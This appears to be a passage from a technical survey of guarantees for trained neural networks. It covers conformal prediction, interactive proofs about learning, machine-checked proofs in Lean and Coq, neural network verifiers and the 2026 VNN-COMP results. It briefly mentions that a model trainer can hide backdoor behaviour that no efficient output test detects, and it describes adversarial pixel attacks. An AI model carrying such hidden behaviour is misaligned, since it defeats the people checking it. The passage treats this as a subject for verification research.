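Held-out data can also provide a set of likely answers for each input. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing this method, conformal prediction, in the 1990s. For example, given a trained classifier and 99 held-out examples, the method scores each example by subtracting from 1 the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. It then sets q to the 90th smallest score. For a new input, it scores each possible answer in the same way and outputs every answer whose score is at most q.

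If the new example is exchangeable with the other 99, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The set therefore contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 90%. This proof works for any classifier, but a bad one will tend to produce large sets. For example, a next-bit predictor can always include the correct bit by giving the set {0, 1}, but that set provides no information about which bit comes next.

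The 90% is an average over inputs, so the method could still fail on every rare input. Exchangeability also excludes many of the sources that a general learner has to predict. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published a version that works on any sequence, even one designed to defeat it. It adjusts its target miss rate after each prediction. With one choice of settings, the target starts at 0.1, falls by 0.009 after every miss and rises by 0.001 after every success.

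If the target falls below 0, the method outputs every answer and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the method outputs no answers and must miss. The target therefore stays between −0.01 and 1.01, which is possible only if the miss rate over 10,000 steps is within one percentage point of 10%. This is one of the few guarantees here that needs no assumption about the source, but a rule that outputs every answer on nine steps out of ten and no answers on the tenth would also meet it.

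### Interactive proofs about learning

A client who pays someone else to train a model might want to know whether another model of the same kind would have had a much lower error rate. A held-out test can show that the model's error rate is 10%, but not whether another could have achieved 1%. In 2021, Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff proposed interactive proofs for this problem. An untrusted prover offers a model, and a verifier with less data, or a cheaper source of data, checks that the model's error is close to the lowest in its class.

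Thresholds on a line show how such a check can work. Each hypothesis predicts 1 for numbers above its threshold and 0 for numbers below. Suppose the prover offers a threshold of 0.5, and 5% of examples are 1s below it and 5% are 0s above it, for a total error of 10%. Any higher threshold still misclassifies those 1s, and any lower threshold still misclassifies those 0s. Every threshold therefore has an error of at least 5%, so the prover's threshold has at most twice the lowest possible error. The verifier can confirm this by estimating the two frequencies, without searching for a better threshold.

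Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for a class of rules with d thresholds, verification needs only about √d examples, whereas learning needs a number proportional to d. They also gave a protocol for functions that are combinations of a few parities, in which the prover can request the label of any input while the verifier needs only random examples. For another class, however, they proved that verification takes almost as many examples as learning.

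Saachi Mutreja and Shafer later proved that for any class of VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d examples. If d were a billion, √d would be only about 32,000, so this result doesn't rule out verifying large networks with relatively few examples. But the known protocols rely on the structure of simple classes, and it isn't clear how to extend them to deep networks. A hypothesis can also be close to the best in its class and still predict badly if nothing in the class fits the data.

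### Rare inputs and changed distributions

A network with low average error can still have a serious fault. In the earlier example of a predictor that sees three bits, suppose the next bit always equals x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are the same in all but one context in a million. One network correctly copies x₁, and another copies x₂.

The two networks have a 99% chance of agreeing on all of 10,000 random contexts. If they do, both have zero measured error on a held-out test and produce the same conformal sets. Their descriptions can also be equally long, in which case their compression bounds are the same. An interactive proof would correctly accept the second network too, because its true error is within a millionth of the best.

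But the second network is wrong whenever x₁ and x₂ differ. If the source changes, its error rate rises to 1/2 when the two bits become independent and to 1 when they become opposites. None of these methods could have revealed this from the 10,000 contexts, because the two networks behaved identically on all of them.

Fresh data can reveal rare errors, but this takes many examples. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million examples without a mistake.

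An error bound that still holds after the source changes requires an assumption about the change. If no input becomes more than K times as likely as before, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of K. On yes-or-no questions, an error limit of 0.012 becomes no better than guessing once K passes about 40. The alternative is to collect labelled examples from the new source. Zhu and colleagues did this for all twelve transfers between their four domains. Every bound was informative, but in three cases it didn't exceed the base model's accuracy.

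Neither approach would help someone who had to choose between the two copying networks before the source changed. With networks this small, though, they could simply evaluate both on all eight contexts.

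## Machine-checked proofs about learning algorithms and their code

The bounds in the previous section are theorems proved on paper, and people apply them using ordinary programs. Either the proof or the program can contain a mistake. A proof assistant is software that checks formal proofs. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. Well-known proof assistants include Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). Users can write both programs and theorems in them, so one tool can check both a theorem about a learning method and a proof that some code implements the method.

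The kernel can't check whether a definition means what its author intended. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, defines the logarithm for every real number and sets log 0 to 0. If someone defined log loss as −log₂ p without treating zero separately, a predictor that gave probability zero to everything that happened would have a loss of 0 bits instead of an infinite loss, and Lean would accept a proof that its score is perfect.

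Assumptions about the data also remain in the trusted base. A theorem can assume that examples are i.i.d., but no proof can show that a particular collection of photographs meets this condition. If the theorem is about a program, the trusted base usually also includes the compiler, the hardware, and anything assumed as an axiom instead of proved.

### A certified error bound for an imported network

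In *Certifying the True Error* (2019), Bagnall and Stewart used Coq to certify the accuracy of a small network trained outside Coq. They formalised the simplest version of the compression bound, which is based on the number of possible networks and gives each a description of the same length.

The Coq proof treats training as an unknown function from training sets to weights and assumes nothing else about it. Bagnall and Stewart could therefore train the network with the TensorFlow library without verifying any of TensorFlow's code.

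Their network classified handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs, with 7,940 weights connecting them. After training, a script wrote the weights into a Coq source file. Coq expanded them into a graph of simple operations and translated the graph into a program that could run on images. The script also generated a theorem for each network, with its description length and the 240,000 training examples filled in. The bounds hold with probability 1 − 10⁻⁹:

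| Bits per weight | Description length in bits | Training accuracy | Bound from training data | Bound from 40,000 held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,944 | 92.5% | 77% | 91% |
| 16 | 127,104 | 95.8% | 53% | 94% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so all four bounds are informative, though the held-out test again gives the better ones.

The percentages are only partly Coq theorems. Coq checked the limit on the probability that measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy by more than a given margin. Bagnall and Stewart then subtracted that margin from an accuracy measured by unverified scripts. They also assumed as axioms two textbook inequalities about probability distributions and the basic operations on vectors and floating-point numbers. The inequalities are well established, so the scripts seem the greater risk. If a script miscounted the correct answers, the certified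 figure would be wrong and Coq would still accept the proof.

The theorem also does not guarantee that training works. Bagnall and Stewart point out that a learning procedure can have a tight bound and still fail to reach a low training error quickly. They contrast their work with that of Selsam, Liang and Dill, who used Lean in 2017 to prove that a program computed its gradients correctly, which is a claim about the code. A proof from another project covers both the method and the code. It shows that a Coq implementation of the perceptron, a single unit with a yes-or-no output, converges if some setting of the weights classifies all the training data correctly.

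### Learning theory in Lean

A bound based on the number of networks is crude, because a million nearly identical networks count as a million separate chances of a misleading result, and it fails for infinite classes. Researchers have formalised several theorems that avoid these problems, starting with simple cases. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019) covers classifiers that compare one number with a threshold.

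A more general approach uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Give each of m examples a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, then find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the labels. The complexity is the average of the resulting correlation. It is 0 for a single fixed function and 1 for a class that can fit any labels. For yes-or-no questions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

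true error ≤ training error + complexity + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Kasaura et al., 2025) proves a bound of this type in Lean. The bound applies to any hypothesis class, but for a network large enough to fit random labels, the Rademacher complexity is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, object that this approach has to account for every function in the class, including those that training would never choose. Their Lean development focuses on functions close to the best one, which gives sharper results. They measure the size of this smaller class by counting how many balls of a given radius are needed to cover it. For example, five intervals of radius 0.1 cover the numbers from 0 to 1, and covering a d-dimensional cube in the same way takes 5^d small cubes. Dudley's theorem, which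 they formalised, combines the counts at every radius into a limit on the error that random noise can cause.

They applied the theory to linear regression, both ordinary and with a cap on the total size of the coefficients. As the amount of data grows, the error bounds shrink at close to the best rate that any method can guarantee. The proof covers every step from an assumption about the data to a bound on the learning method's error, but the method fits a linear formula, not a deep network.

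The development contains about 30,000 lines of Lean. People planned the proofs and divided them into lemmas. An AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, wrote the formal steps during about 500 hours of supervised work. The finished proofs have no gaps and add no axioms. Readers don't have to trust the agent, because Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. But somebody still has to read the definitions and final statements, because a theorem can be weaker than its name suggests.

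Formalisation also brings out conditions that textbooks leave unstated. For instance, Zhang and colleagues needed an inequality that limits how much a function g of Gaussian random numbers can vary, given its slopes. Their Lean version requires g² log g² to have a finite average, but their statement of the theorem in words doesn't mention this condition.

### One definition for running and proving

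Bagnall and Stewart needed a script to translate their network from TensorFlow into Coq. Such a translation can change the function the network computes, for example by treating the edges of an image differently, and the proof then doesn't apply to the network that is actually run. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these translations by defining the network once in Lean and using that definition for both execution and proof.

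TorchLean has an interface like that of PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks. It turns a program into a graph with one node for each operation, such as multiplying by a weight matrix. Each node records the operation, where its inputs come from and the shape of its output. Every operation has a mathematical meaning in Lean, and evaluating the nodes in order defines what the whole network computes. Because shapes are part of the definitions, Lean rejects programs that combine arrays with incompatible shapes. Ordinary libraries sometimes stretch one array to match another, and may do so along the wrong axis without warning.

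The main theorem about training concerns backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients. For the one-unit network in the first section, it guarantees that backpropagation gives the correct slope for b, −0.72. The table shows the status of this and other claims about TorchLean.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation gives the exact gradient over the real numbers | Proved, if each operation has a correct derivative rule |
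| The graph computes the same function as the user's program | Proved for a limited class of programs |
| Computed ranges contain all the network's possible outputs | Proved for some operations |
| Lean's bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic agrees with exact arithmetic rounded after every operation | Proved for basic operations, if all results are finite |
| The chip that runs the network agrees with the bit-level model | Assumed |

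One of TorchLean's theorems shows why the definitions matter. FlashAttention is a fast way to compute attention, the operation that gives a Transformer access to earlier symbols. George and colleagues prove that it equals ordinary attention, but their schematic listing defines it as ordinary attention, so the proof is a single word. They state that the theorem doesn't verify the program that computes FlashAttention on a chip.

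The networks with checked properties are small. One is a linear classifier that recognizes digits from 64 pixels. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean confirmed for 318 that changing every pixel by up to 0.02 could not change the answer. TorchLean's own methods proved the required property in 6 of 30 benchmark problems about larger digit classifiers. An outside solver reported success in 13, but its results count only after Lean has rechecked them. (The next section explains how such methods work.) TorchLean can also run language models and image generators, but George and colleagues present these as demonstrations of the software, without proofs of how the trained networks behave.

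### Why a proof over real numbers can fail on a chip

Large networks usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which split long sums among many small processors. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps only 24 significant binary digits, so it can't represent odd whole numbers above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. Suppose a network adds four terms,

2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴

and reports "safe" if the total is above 0.5. Over the real numbers the total is 2. A computer that adds from left to right rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴, does the same with the next 1, and ends with 0. If it adds the first two terms and the last two separately, then combines the results, it gets 1. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 2. On a GPU the order can change from one run to the next, so a network that provably always reports "safe" may sometimes report the opposite.

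Log loss has a similar problem. Computing it from a network's raw scores involves a sum such as e¹⁰⁰ + e⁹⁹, which is too large for 32-bit arithmetic. The program gets infinity, although the logarithm of the sum is only about 100.3. Rearranging the formula as 100 + ln(1 + e⁻¹) avoids the overflow. The two formulas are equal over the real numbers, so a proof that uses real arithmetic applies equally to the safe program and the faulty one.

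George and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited rounding errors to refute claims that verified networks were robust to small changes in their input. They also cite a 2025 paper by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, who argue that a verifier can be sound for real arithmetic but not for the network as deployed.

TorchLean handles rounding in two ways. Its bit-level model reproduces 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean, including infinities and undefined results. A simpler model computes each operation exactly and then rounds, so the errors can be added up across a whole network. In the four-term sum, each of the three additions can be off by at most 1, so the total can be off by at most 3. This error bound is too large to prove that the result exceeds 0.5, so the faulty claim fails.

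The bit-level model is very slow. For one stage of work on a small neural controller, Python took about 0.015 seconds and TorchLean took 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. The benchmark checks on digit classifiers instead used Lean's fast built-in arithmetic, which the kernel cannot inspect. There is also no proof that any particular GPU follows the bit-level model, so a theorem about a deployed network has to list assumptions about rounding, the order of additions and the treatment of very small numbers. Functions such as exponentials need further assumptions, because the main standard for floating-point arithmetic doesn't fix their results, so two machines that follow it can give different results.

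### From a network to a whole physical system

Bagnall and Stewart suggested that an error bound could serve as the specification of a network inside a larger verified system. For example, it might help to show that a brake controller will probably apply enough force. This is difficult for a controller that acts repeatedly, because its actions affect what it observes next, so its inputs aren't i.i.d. Even if the bound held, a car that brakes correctly 99% of the time may still crash.

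*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a property that the network must have on every relevant input. Its main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, a network receives the current and previous readings of a position sensor and changes the car's sideways velocity. The wind shifts by at most 1 per step, and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The aim is to prove that the car stays on the road however long it drives.

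The proof has two parts. First, a solver designed for neural networks shows that if the current reading s and the previous reading s₋ both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then

|output + 2s − s₋| < 1.25

Second, a proof assistant shows that every controller with this property keeps the car on the road. The second part is a mathematical induction over time. Suppose the car's current position p and previous position p₋ are both within 3 units of the centre, so the readings are within 3.25. With the same wind and velocity as before, the car would move the same distance again and reach 2p − p₋. The controller adds s₋ − 2s, give or take 1.25, and the wind adds at most 1 in either direction. The next position is therefore

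2(p − s) − (p₋ − s₋) + controller deviation + wind shift

The sensor errors contribute at most 0.5 and 0.25. Adding 1.25 and 1 gives a total below 3, so the car is still on the road. The same argument applies to the next step.

Earlier work by Teuber and colleagues combined the two parts of such a proof by hand. Daggitt and colleagues generate both parts from one specification in a language called Vehicle, so the solver and the proof assistant are less likely to use different versions of the property. They completed the car proof in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and the commercial system Imandra. They also used Rocq to verify a medical device with a neural controller, whose state changes continuously according to differential equations. They believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that such a system stays safe indefinitely.

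The combined result still depends on the solver being correct, unless the solver also produces a proof that the proof assistant can check. Rounding is less of a problem here because the specification can include a margin. If rounding changes the output by less than 0.01, the solver only has to prove a limit of 1.24 over the real numbers.

The specification for the car is easy to write because a simple formula, s₋ − 2s, would keep it on the road, and the network only has to stay close to that formula. For an inductive learner, the equivalent would be a proof that the network's predictions stay close to those of an ideal mixture on every input, but the approximation gap η limits only the average distance.

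### What a proof for a large model would need

None of these projects connects an assumption about the data to the behaviour of a large trained model. Zhang and colleagues cover linear regression, and Bagnall and Stewart's network has fewer than 8,000 weights. George and colleagues formalise a theorem that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some network with one hidden layer can approximate it, but the theorem doesn't imply that training will find that network. A proof assistant can't supply the missing connection by itself, because nobody can predict on paper which weights training will find.

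The compression bounds for language models do not require such a prediction. Checking their proofs in Lean or Coq looks feasible, since the main steps resemble those that Bagnall and Stewart formalised. Verifying the measured loss that goes into the bound would be harder. If the slowdown were the same as for the neural controller, a computation that takes a day on ordinary hardware would take about 220 years in TorchLean's bit-level model. Measuring the loss on a random sample of a few thousand documents would greatly reduce the work and widen the margin only slightly.

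Even then, the certified result would be a bound on average loss. The induction in the car example needs the network to respond correctly at every step, so such a bound would not have been enough.

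## Proving what a trained network does on a set of inputs

The proof about the car in a crosswind relied on a solver to show that the controller's output stayed within limits for every pair of sensor readings in a certain range. Such solvers are called neural network verifiers. Given a network f with fixed weights, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, a verifier tries to prove that

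for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

or to find a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. It doesn't matter how training found the weights or how likely each input is, so a verifier could tell apart the two copying networks from earlier, however rarely they disagree.

The most studied property is local robustness. For this property, X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and Y contains the outputs that give the photograph's correct class. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a sloth that a classifier labels correctly with over 99% confidence. A change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel makes the classifier over 99% confident that the image shows a race car. A search for such images is called an attack, and a failed attack doesn't prove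 that none exist. The paper reports that many networks that looked robust against weak attacks had close to 0% accuracy against stronger ones.

### Intervals and cases

Many of the networks that people verify are built from ReLU units. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two such units:

u = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

v = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

output = u + v

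The output is the distance between x₁ and x₂, so it never exceeds 1. To prove this, a verifier can start with interval bound propagation, which replaces every number with a range and carries the ranges forward. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so u and v each lie between 0 and 1, and the computed range for the output is 0 to 2.

That range is correct but too wide, because the intervals don't capture that u and v can't both be positive. A verifier that accepts a claim only when the whole computed range lies in Y is sound, meaning it never accepts a false claim. But it is incomplete, because it can't prove some true claims, such as this one.

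Splitting X into two cases solves the problem. If x₁ is at least x₂, then u lies between 0 and 1 and v is 0, so the output lies between 0 and 1. The other case is the same with u and v exchanged. The two cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

The number of cases can double with every unit that needs a split. Suppose a larger network contains n copies of this one, each with its own pair of inputs, and adds up their outputs. The total never exceeds n. Splitting k of the copies lowers the interval bound on the total to 2n − k, so proving the limit of n this way requires splitting all n copies and checking 2ⁿ cases, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 copies.

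### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation often removes the need to split. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Therefore

u + v ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, which proves the claim in one step. For n copies, the same calculation gives a limit of n without any splitting.

In general, if z lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, the upper line is h(z − l)/(h − l). The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. Every such α gives a valid bound, so a verifier can use gradient ascent to search for the tightest one, and a poor search can't make the result false. Other verifiers track dependencies with zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that a zonotope describes a set of points as a centre plus multiples of several unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Two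 quantities that depend on the same unknown can cancel, as x₁ and x₂ did here.

Linear bounds can also be too loose. Take d between −1 and 1 and the output

ReLU(d + ½) − ReLU(d − ½)

This never exceeds 1, but the best choice of lines only proves a limit of 1.125. Splitting into two cases at d = ½ proves the limit of 1, because below ½ the subtracted term is 0 and the other term is at most 1, and above ½ the difference is exactly 1.

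Branch and bound combines the two methods. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole of X. If they don't prove the claim, it splits X, often on the sign of one unit's input, and repeats the process on each part until it has proved the claim on every part or found a counterexample. Once the signs of all the units' inputs are fixed, a ReLU network is a linear function, so for properties that linear inequalities can express, the procedure always finishes if it has enough time. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of signs.

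### The worst case

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means the problem is NP-hard, but a counterexample is easy to check once found.

Verifying a network is hard in general because logic puzzles can be turned into verification problems. Take a puzzle that asks for yes-or-no values satisfying a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". This clause fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for all other yes-or-no values, so a sum of such units, one per clause, is 0 exactly when the values satisfy every clause. But the network's inputs can also be fractions, and setting them all to ½ makes the sum 0 too. To rule this out, the network computes a second sum, adding up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over every input x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive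 in between. A verifier that can decide whether both sums can be 0 at once could also solve the puzzle, and no known algorithm solves all such puzzles efficiently.

The theorem is about the hardest networks, so it doesn't imply that any particular network, or the kind that training usually produces, is hard to verify. Size alone doesn't determine difficulty. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four verifiers solved all 100 networks in a set encoding random puzzles with up to 100 variables, although random puzzles of this size are usually easy for modern logic solvers too.

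A verifier can also avoid the worst case by sometimes returning "unknown". *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives NP-hardness as the reason verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete. Difficult cases can also be deliberate. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no efficient test of its outputs will find.

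### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026, the organisers ran 13 verifiers on hardware of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines adjustable linear bounds with branch and bound on GPUs. It settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

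| Networks | Number of weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for rewordings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Safe turning advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision Transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Robust to pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Robust to pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
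| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Robust to pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Robust to pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first posed the verification problems for the aircraft networks, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

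VGG-16, the largest network in the table, was among the easiest to verify. The winner proved all of its properties, which range from a change in one pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values. Difficulty depends on how many units can have either sign within X, so even a large network can be easy to verify if X is small enough.

The overall figure of 94% doesn't estimate how often verification would succeed on an ordinary network. Participants proposed many of the benchmarks themselves, and for several they removed the properties that a basic method could already prove. They also set time limits and simplified some networks so that current verifiers could handle them.

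### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. The competition organisers can't usually check a claim that no counterexample exists. They count it as wrong only if another verifier finds a counterexample that passes their check, so a false proof can go unnoticed.

Eight of the 13 verifiers received at least one penalty for an incorrect result. Agate had 955, and its developer partly blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. These totals combine false proofs with counterexamples that failed the check, so they don't measure unsoundness alone. The winner had one penalty, on a problem that no other verifier answered. That penalty was probably for an invalid counterexample, since nothing else in the results could have contradicted a proof.

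On the Transformer benchmark, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while the winner reported 123. ACT may have a better method, but it also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. Another benchmark tests for unsoundness by including networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

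Vibecheck, which its two developers built in about two months using Claude Code, mostly with Opus 4.8, came second. It settled 3,108 problems without a penalty. This is good evidence that it works well, but the evidence for its correctness comes from testing, so anyone who relies on its answers has to trust the whole program. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, though these proofs would still have to deal with rounding errors.

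### Transformers

Attention makes Transformers harder to bound because it multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. If a lies between −1 and 1, simple interval arithmetic places a × a between −1 and 1, although a × a can never be negative. Errors like this grow from layer to layer.

The networks in the Transformer benchmark therefore have only two or three layers and use a simpler replacement for one standard operation. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Another benchmark has image generators, some containing Transformers, with 500,000 to 68 million weights. The winner settled 20 of the 21 problems in that benchmark, but the generators have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges directly.

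*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a method based on zonotopes to the full GPT-2 small model, with its 124 million weights. The method tries to certify that the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input text change by up to 0.002. It succeeded for 40% of 50 samples. To allow for approximation errors, it multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2. With a factor of 1.5, the success rate was 54%, but tests found some false certificates. The larger factor removed every known false certificate in 450 tests on two models. This makes the certificates more credible, but a factor chosen by testing gives less assurance than a proof that the bounds are sound.

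Even a fully sound version would guarantee little about language. Replacing a word usually changes these numbers by far more than 0.002, so the set X probably contains no other text. A useful property would have to cover many different texts, and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 4 × 10³⁷ texts of eight tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only observes the model's outputs may have to try every text in the set. The alternative is to describe the set by a rule, such as a grammar, and use the network's structure to reason about all the set's members together. Researchers can do this for small networks, but the GPT-2 result does not come close to it, and Meta's largest LLaMA2 model has over 500 times as many weights as GPT-2.

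### Training for verification

Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how easy they are to verify. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(5x) − ReLU(4x) equals x, but interval arithmetic only bounds it between −4 and 5. ReLU(x) computes the same function, and interval arithmetic gives its exact range. One of the competition's benchmarks makes networks harder to verify by rewriting them into equivalent ones with more units whose inputs can have either sign.

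Certified training favours networks that are easy to verify. At each step, it sends a box of inputs through the network instead of a single example and computes an upper limit on the loss anywhere in the box. Interval bounds are quick to compute and have gradients, so gradient descent can lower this limit directly. Kohli and colleagues reported that training with simple intervals gave better provable error rates than earlier methods. This was surprising because the intervals are so loose, but training compensates by finding weights that make them tighter.

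Training networks in this way lowers their accuracy. The competition report gives results for such networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the class.

| Permitted change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
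|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The smaller change, 2/255, is about 0.0078, the same size as the one that caused the sloth to be classified as a race car. Requiring robustness to changes four times as large lowers the standard network's ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. Image classifiers trained without this requirement have exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for years, but they often have different architectures, so the difference in accuracy isn't entirely due to certified training.

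With the smaller change, the wide network is more accurate on ordinary images but has a lower certified accuracy. The verifier left more than twice as many of the wide network's images unsettled, so the lower certified accuracy doesn't show that the network is less robust. If all the unsettled images were robust, the wide network would have the higher certified accuracy.

Certified accuracy is also measured on a sample of images. Each proof covers one test photograph and the images close to it, so a new photograph needs a new proof. If new photographs come from the same distribution as the test set, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound, with high probability, on the share for which the network is not robust to small changes. The existing proofs remain true if the source of photographs changes, but the bound may no longer hold.

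### The missing specification

Closeness to a known input is easy to specify, because it only means that no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. But Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that correct behaviour in general is often hard to state precisely.

For the competition's sentence classifiers, the inputs in the specification may not match the sentences that users write. One classifier is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers took example sentences, generated rewordings of each, and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. For each sentence, X is the smallest box that contains all its versions. A proof for this box covers every generated rewording, but a user's own wording may fall outside it. The box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, so the counterexamples that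 the winner found for 662 of the 1,080 boxes aren't necessarily questions that a user could ask.

The main property of interest in an inductive learner is that it predicts well in new environments. This property can't be expressed as a set of acceptable outputs, because whether a prediction is good depends on the source as well as the input.

A designer can instead require the network's output to stay close to a known formula, as in the car example. One of the competition's benchmarks does this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, comparing its output with a linear formula in each of 60 regions. The winner proved that the network stayed within the permitted margin in 59 regions and found a counterexample in the other.

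For a sequence predictor, the formula could be an exact Bayesian mixture such as CTW. If a verifier proved that a network's probability for the next bit was within 0.01 of CTW's on every context of up to 256 bits, the squared distance between their predictions would be at most 2 × 0.01² at each step, and would total at most about 0.05 over 256 bits. Unlike the bound based on the approximation gap η, this bound would hold in every environment, however small its prior weight.

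None of the competition's benchmarks tests a property like this. Proving it would be difficult, because there are about 10⁷⁷ contexts of 256 bits and the verifier would have to bound CTW's calculation as well as the network's. The proof would also have limited practical use, since someone who can run CTW doesn't need a network that imitates it. For text from the internet, where a network is most useful, there is no known exact predictor to put into the specification.

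### A claimed limit on all verifiers

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can overcome. Hasan uses a string x to encode one input, the system's output and a policy, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies with the policy. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The theorem says that for any sound formal system and every large enough n, the system can't prove any statement of the form

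P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose the system could prove, for arbitrarily large n, that a specific x cannot be printed by any program shorter than n bits. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one for a given n, and print the x in that proof. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits, or a small multiple of that, to specify n. For large n, the program is shorter than n bits, which contradicts what was proven about x.

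Hasan also assumes that compliant behaviour is common, meaning that for infinitely many lengths m, at least a fixed fraction of all m-bit strings comply. Since most strings have no short description, some compliant strings must be very complex. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case whose complexity exceeds a given bound.

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The proof only uses the claim that K(x) is greater than n, and Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that formal systems can't prove such claims for large n. A verifier doesn't need to prove that a case is complex to prove that it complies. Suppose the policy requires the first bit of x to be 0. Half of all strings comply, so Hasan's assumption holds, but a verifier can certify every compliant string by reading one bit, without proving anything about the string's complexity.

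For some policies, no sound verifier can certify every compliant output. An example is a policy that requires the output to be a computer program that never halts. This limit follows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem and doesn't depend on how common compliance is.

A neural network that runs on a digital computer with inputs of fixed size has only finitely many possible inputs. By trying them all, a program could in principle settle any computable property of the network's outputs, including the properties that neural network verifiers check, but this would take too long in practice.

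Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead, which a later section discusses. There may be good reasons to do this, but it can't get around the claimed limit, because if a formal system has no proof that an output complies, there is no proof in that system to attach.

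## Proofs built from an explanation of the network

A general-purpose verifier works from the weights without using any knowledge of what the network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network's weights implement, and their findings can make a proof much shorter. If researchers can prove from the weights that 90 of a network's 100 input bits have no effect on its output, checking the output for every possible input takes 1,024 evaluations instead of about 10³⁰.

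### Finding the largest of four numbers

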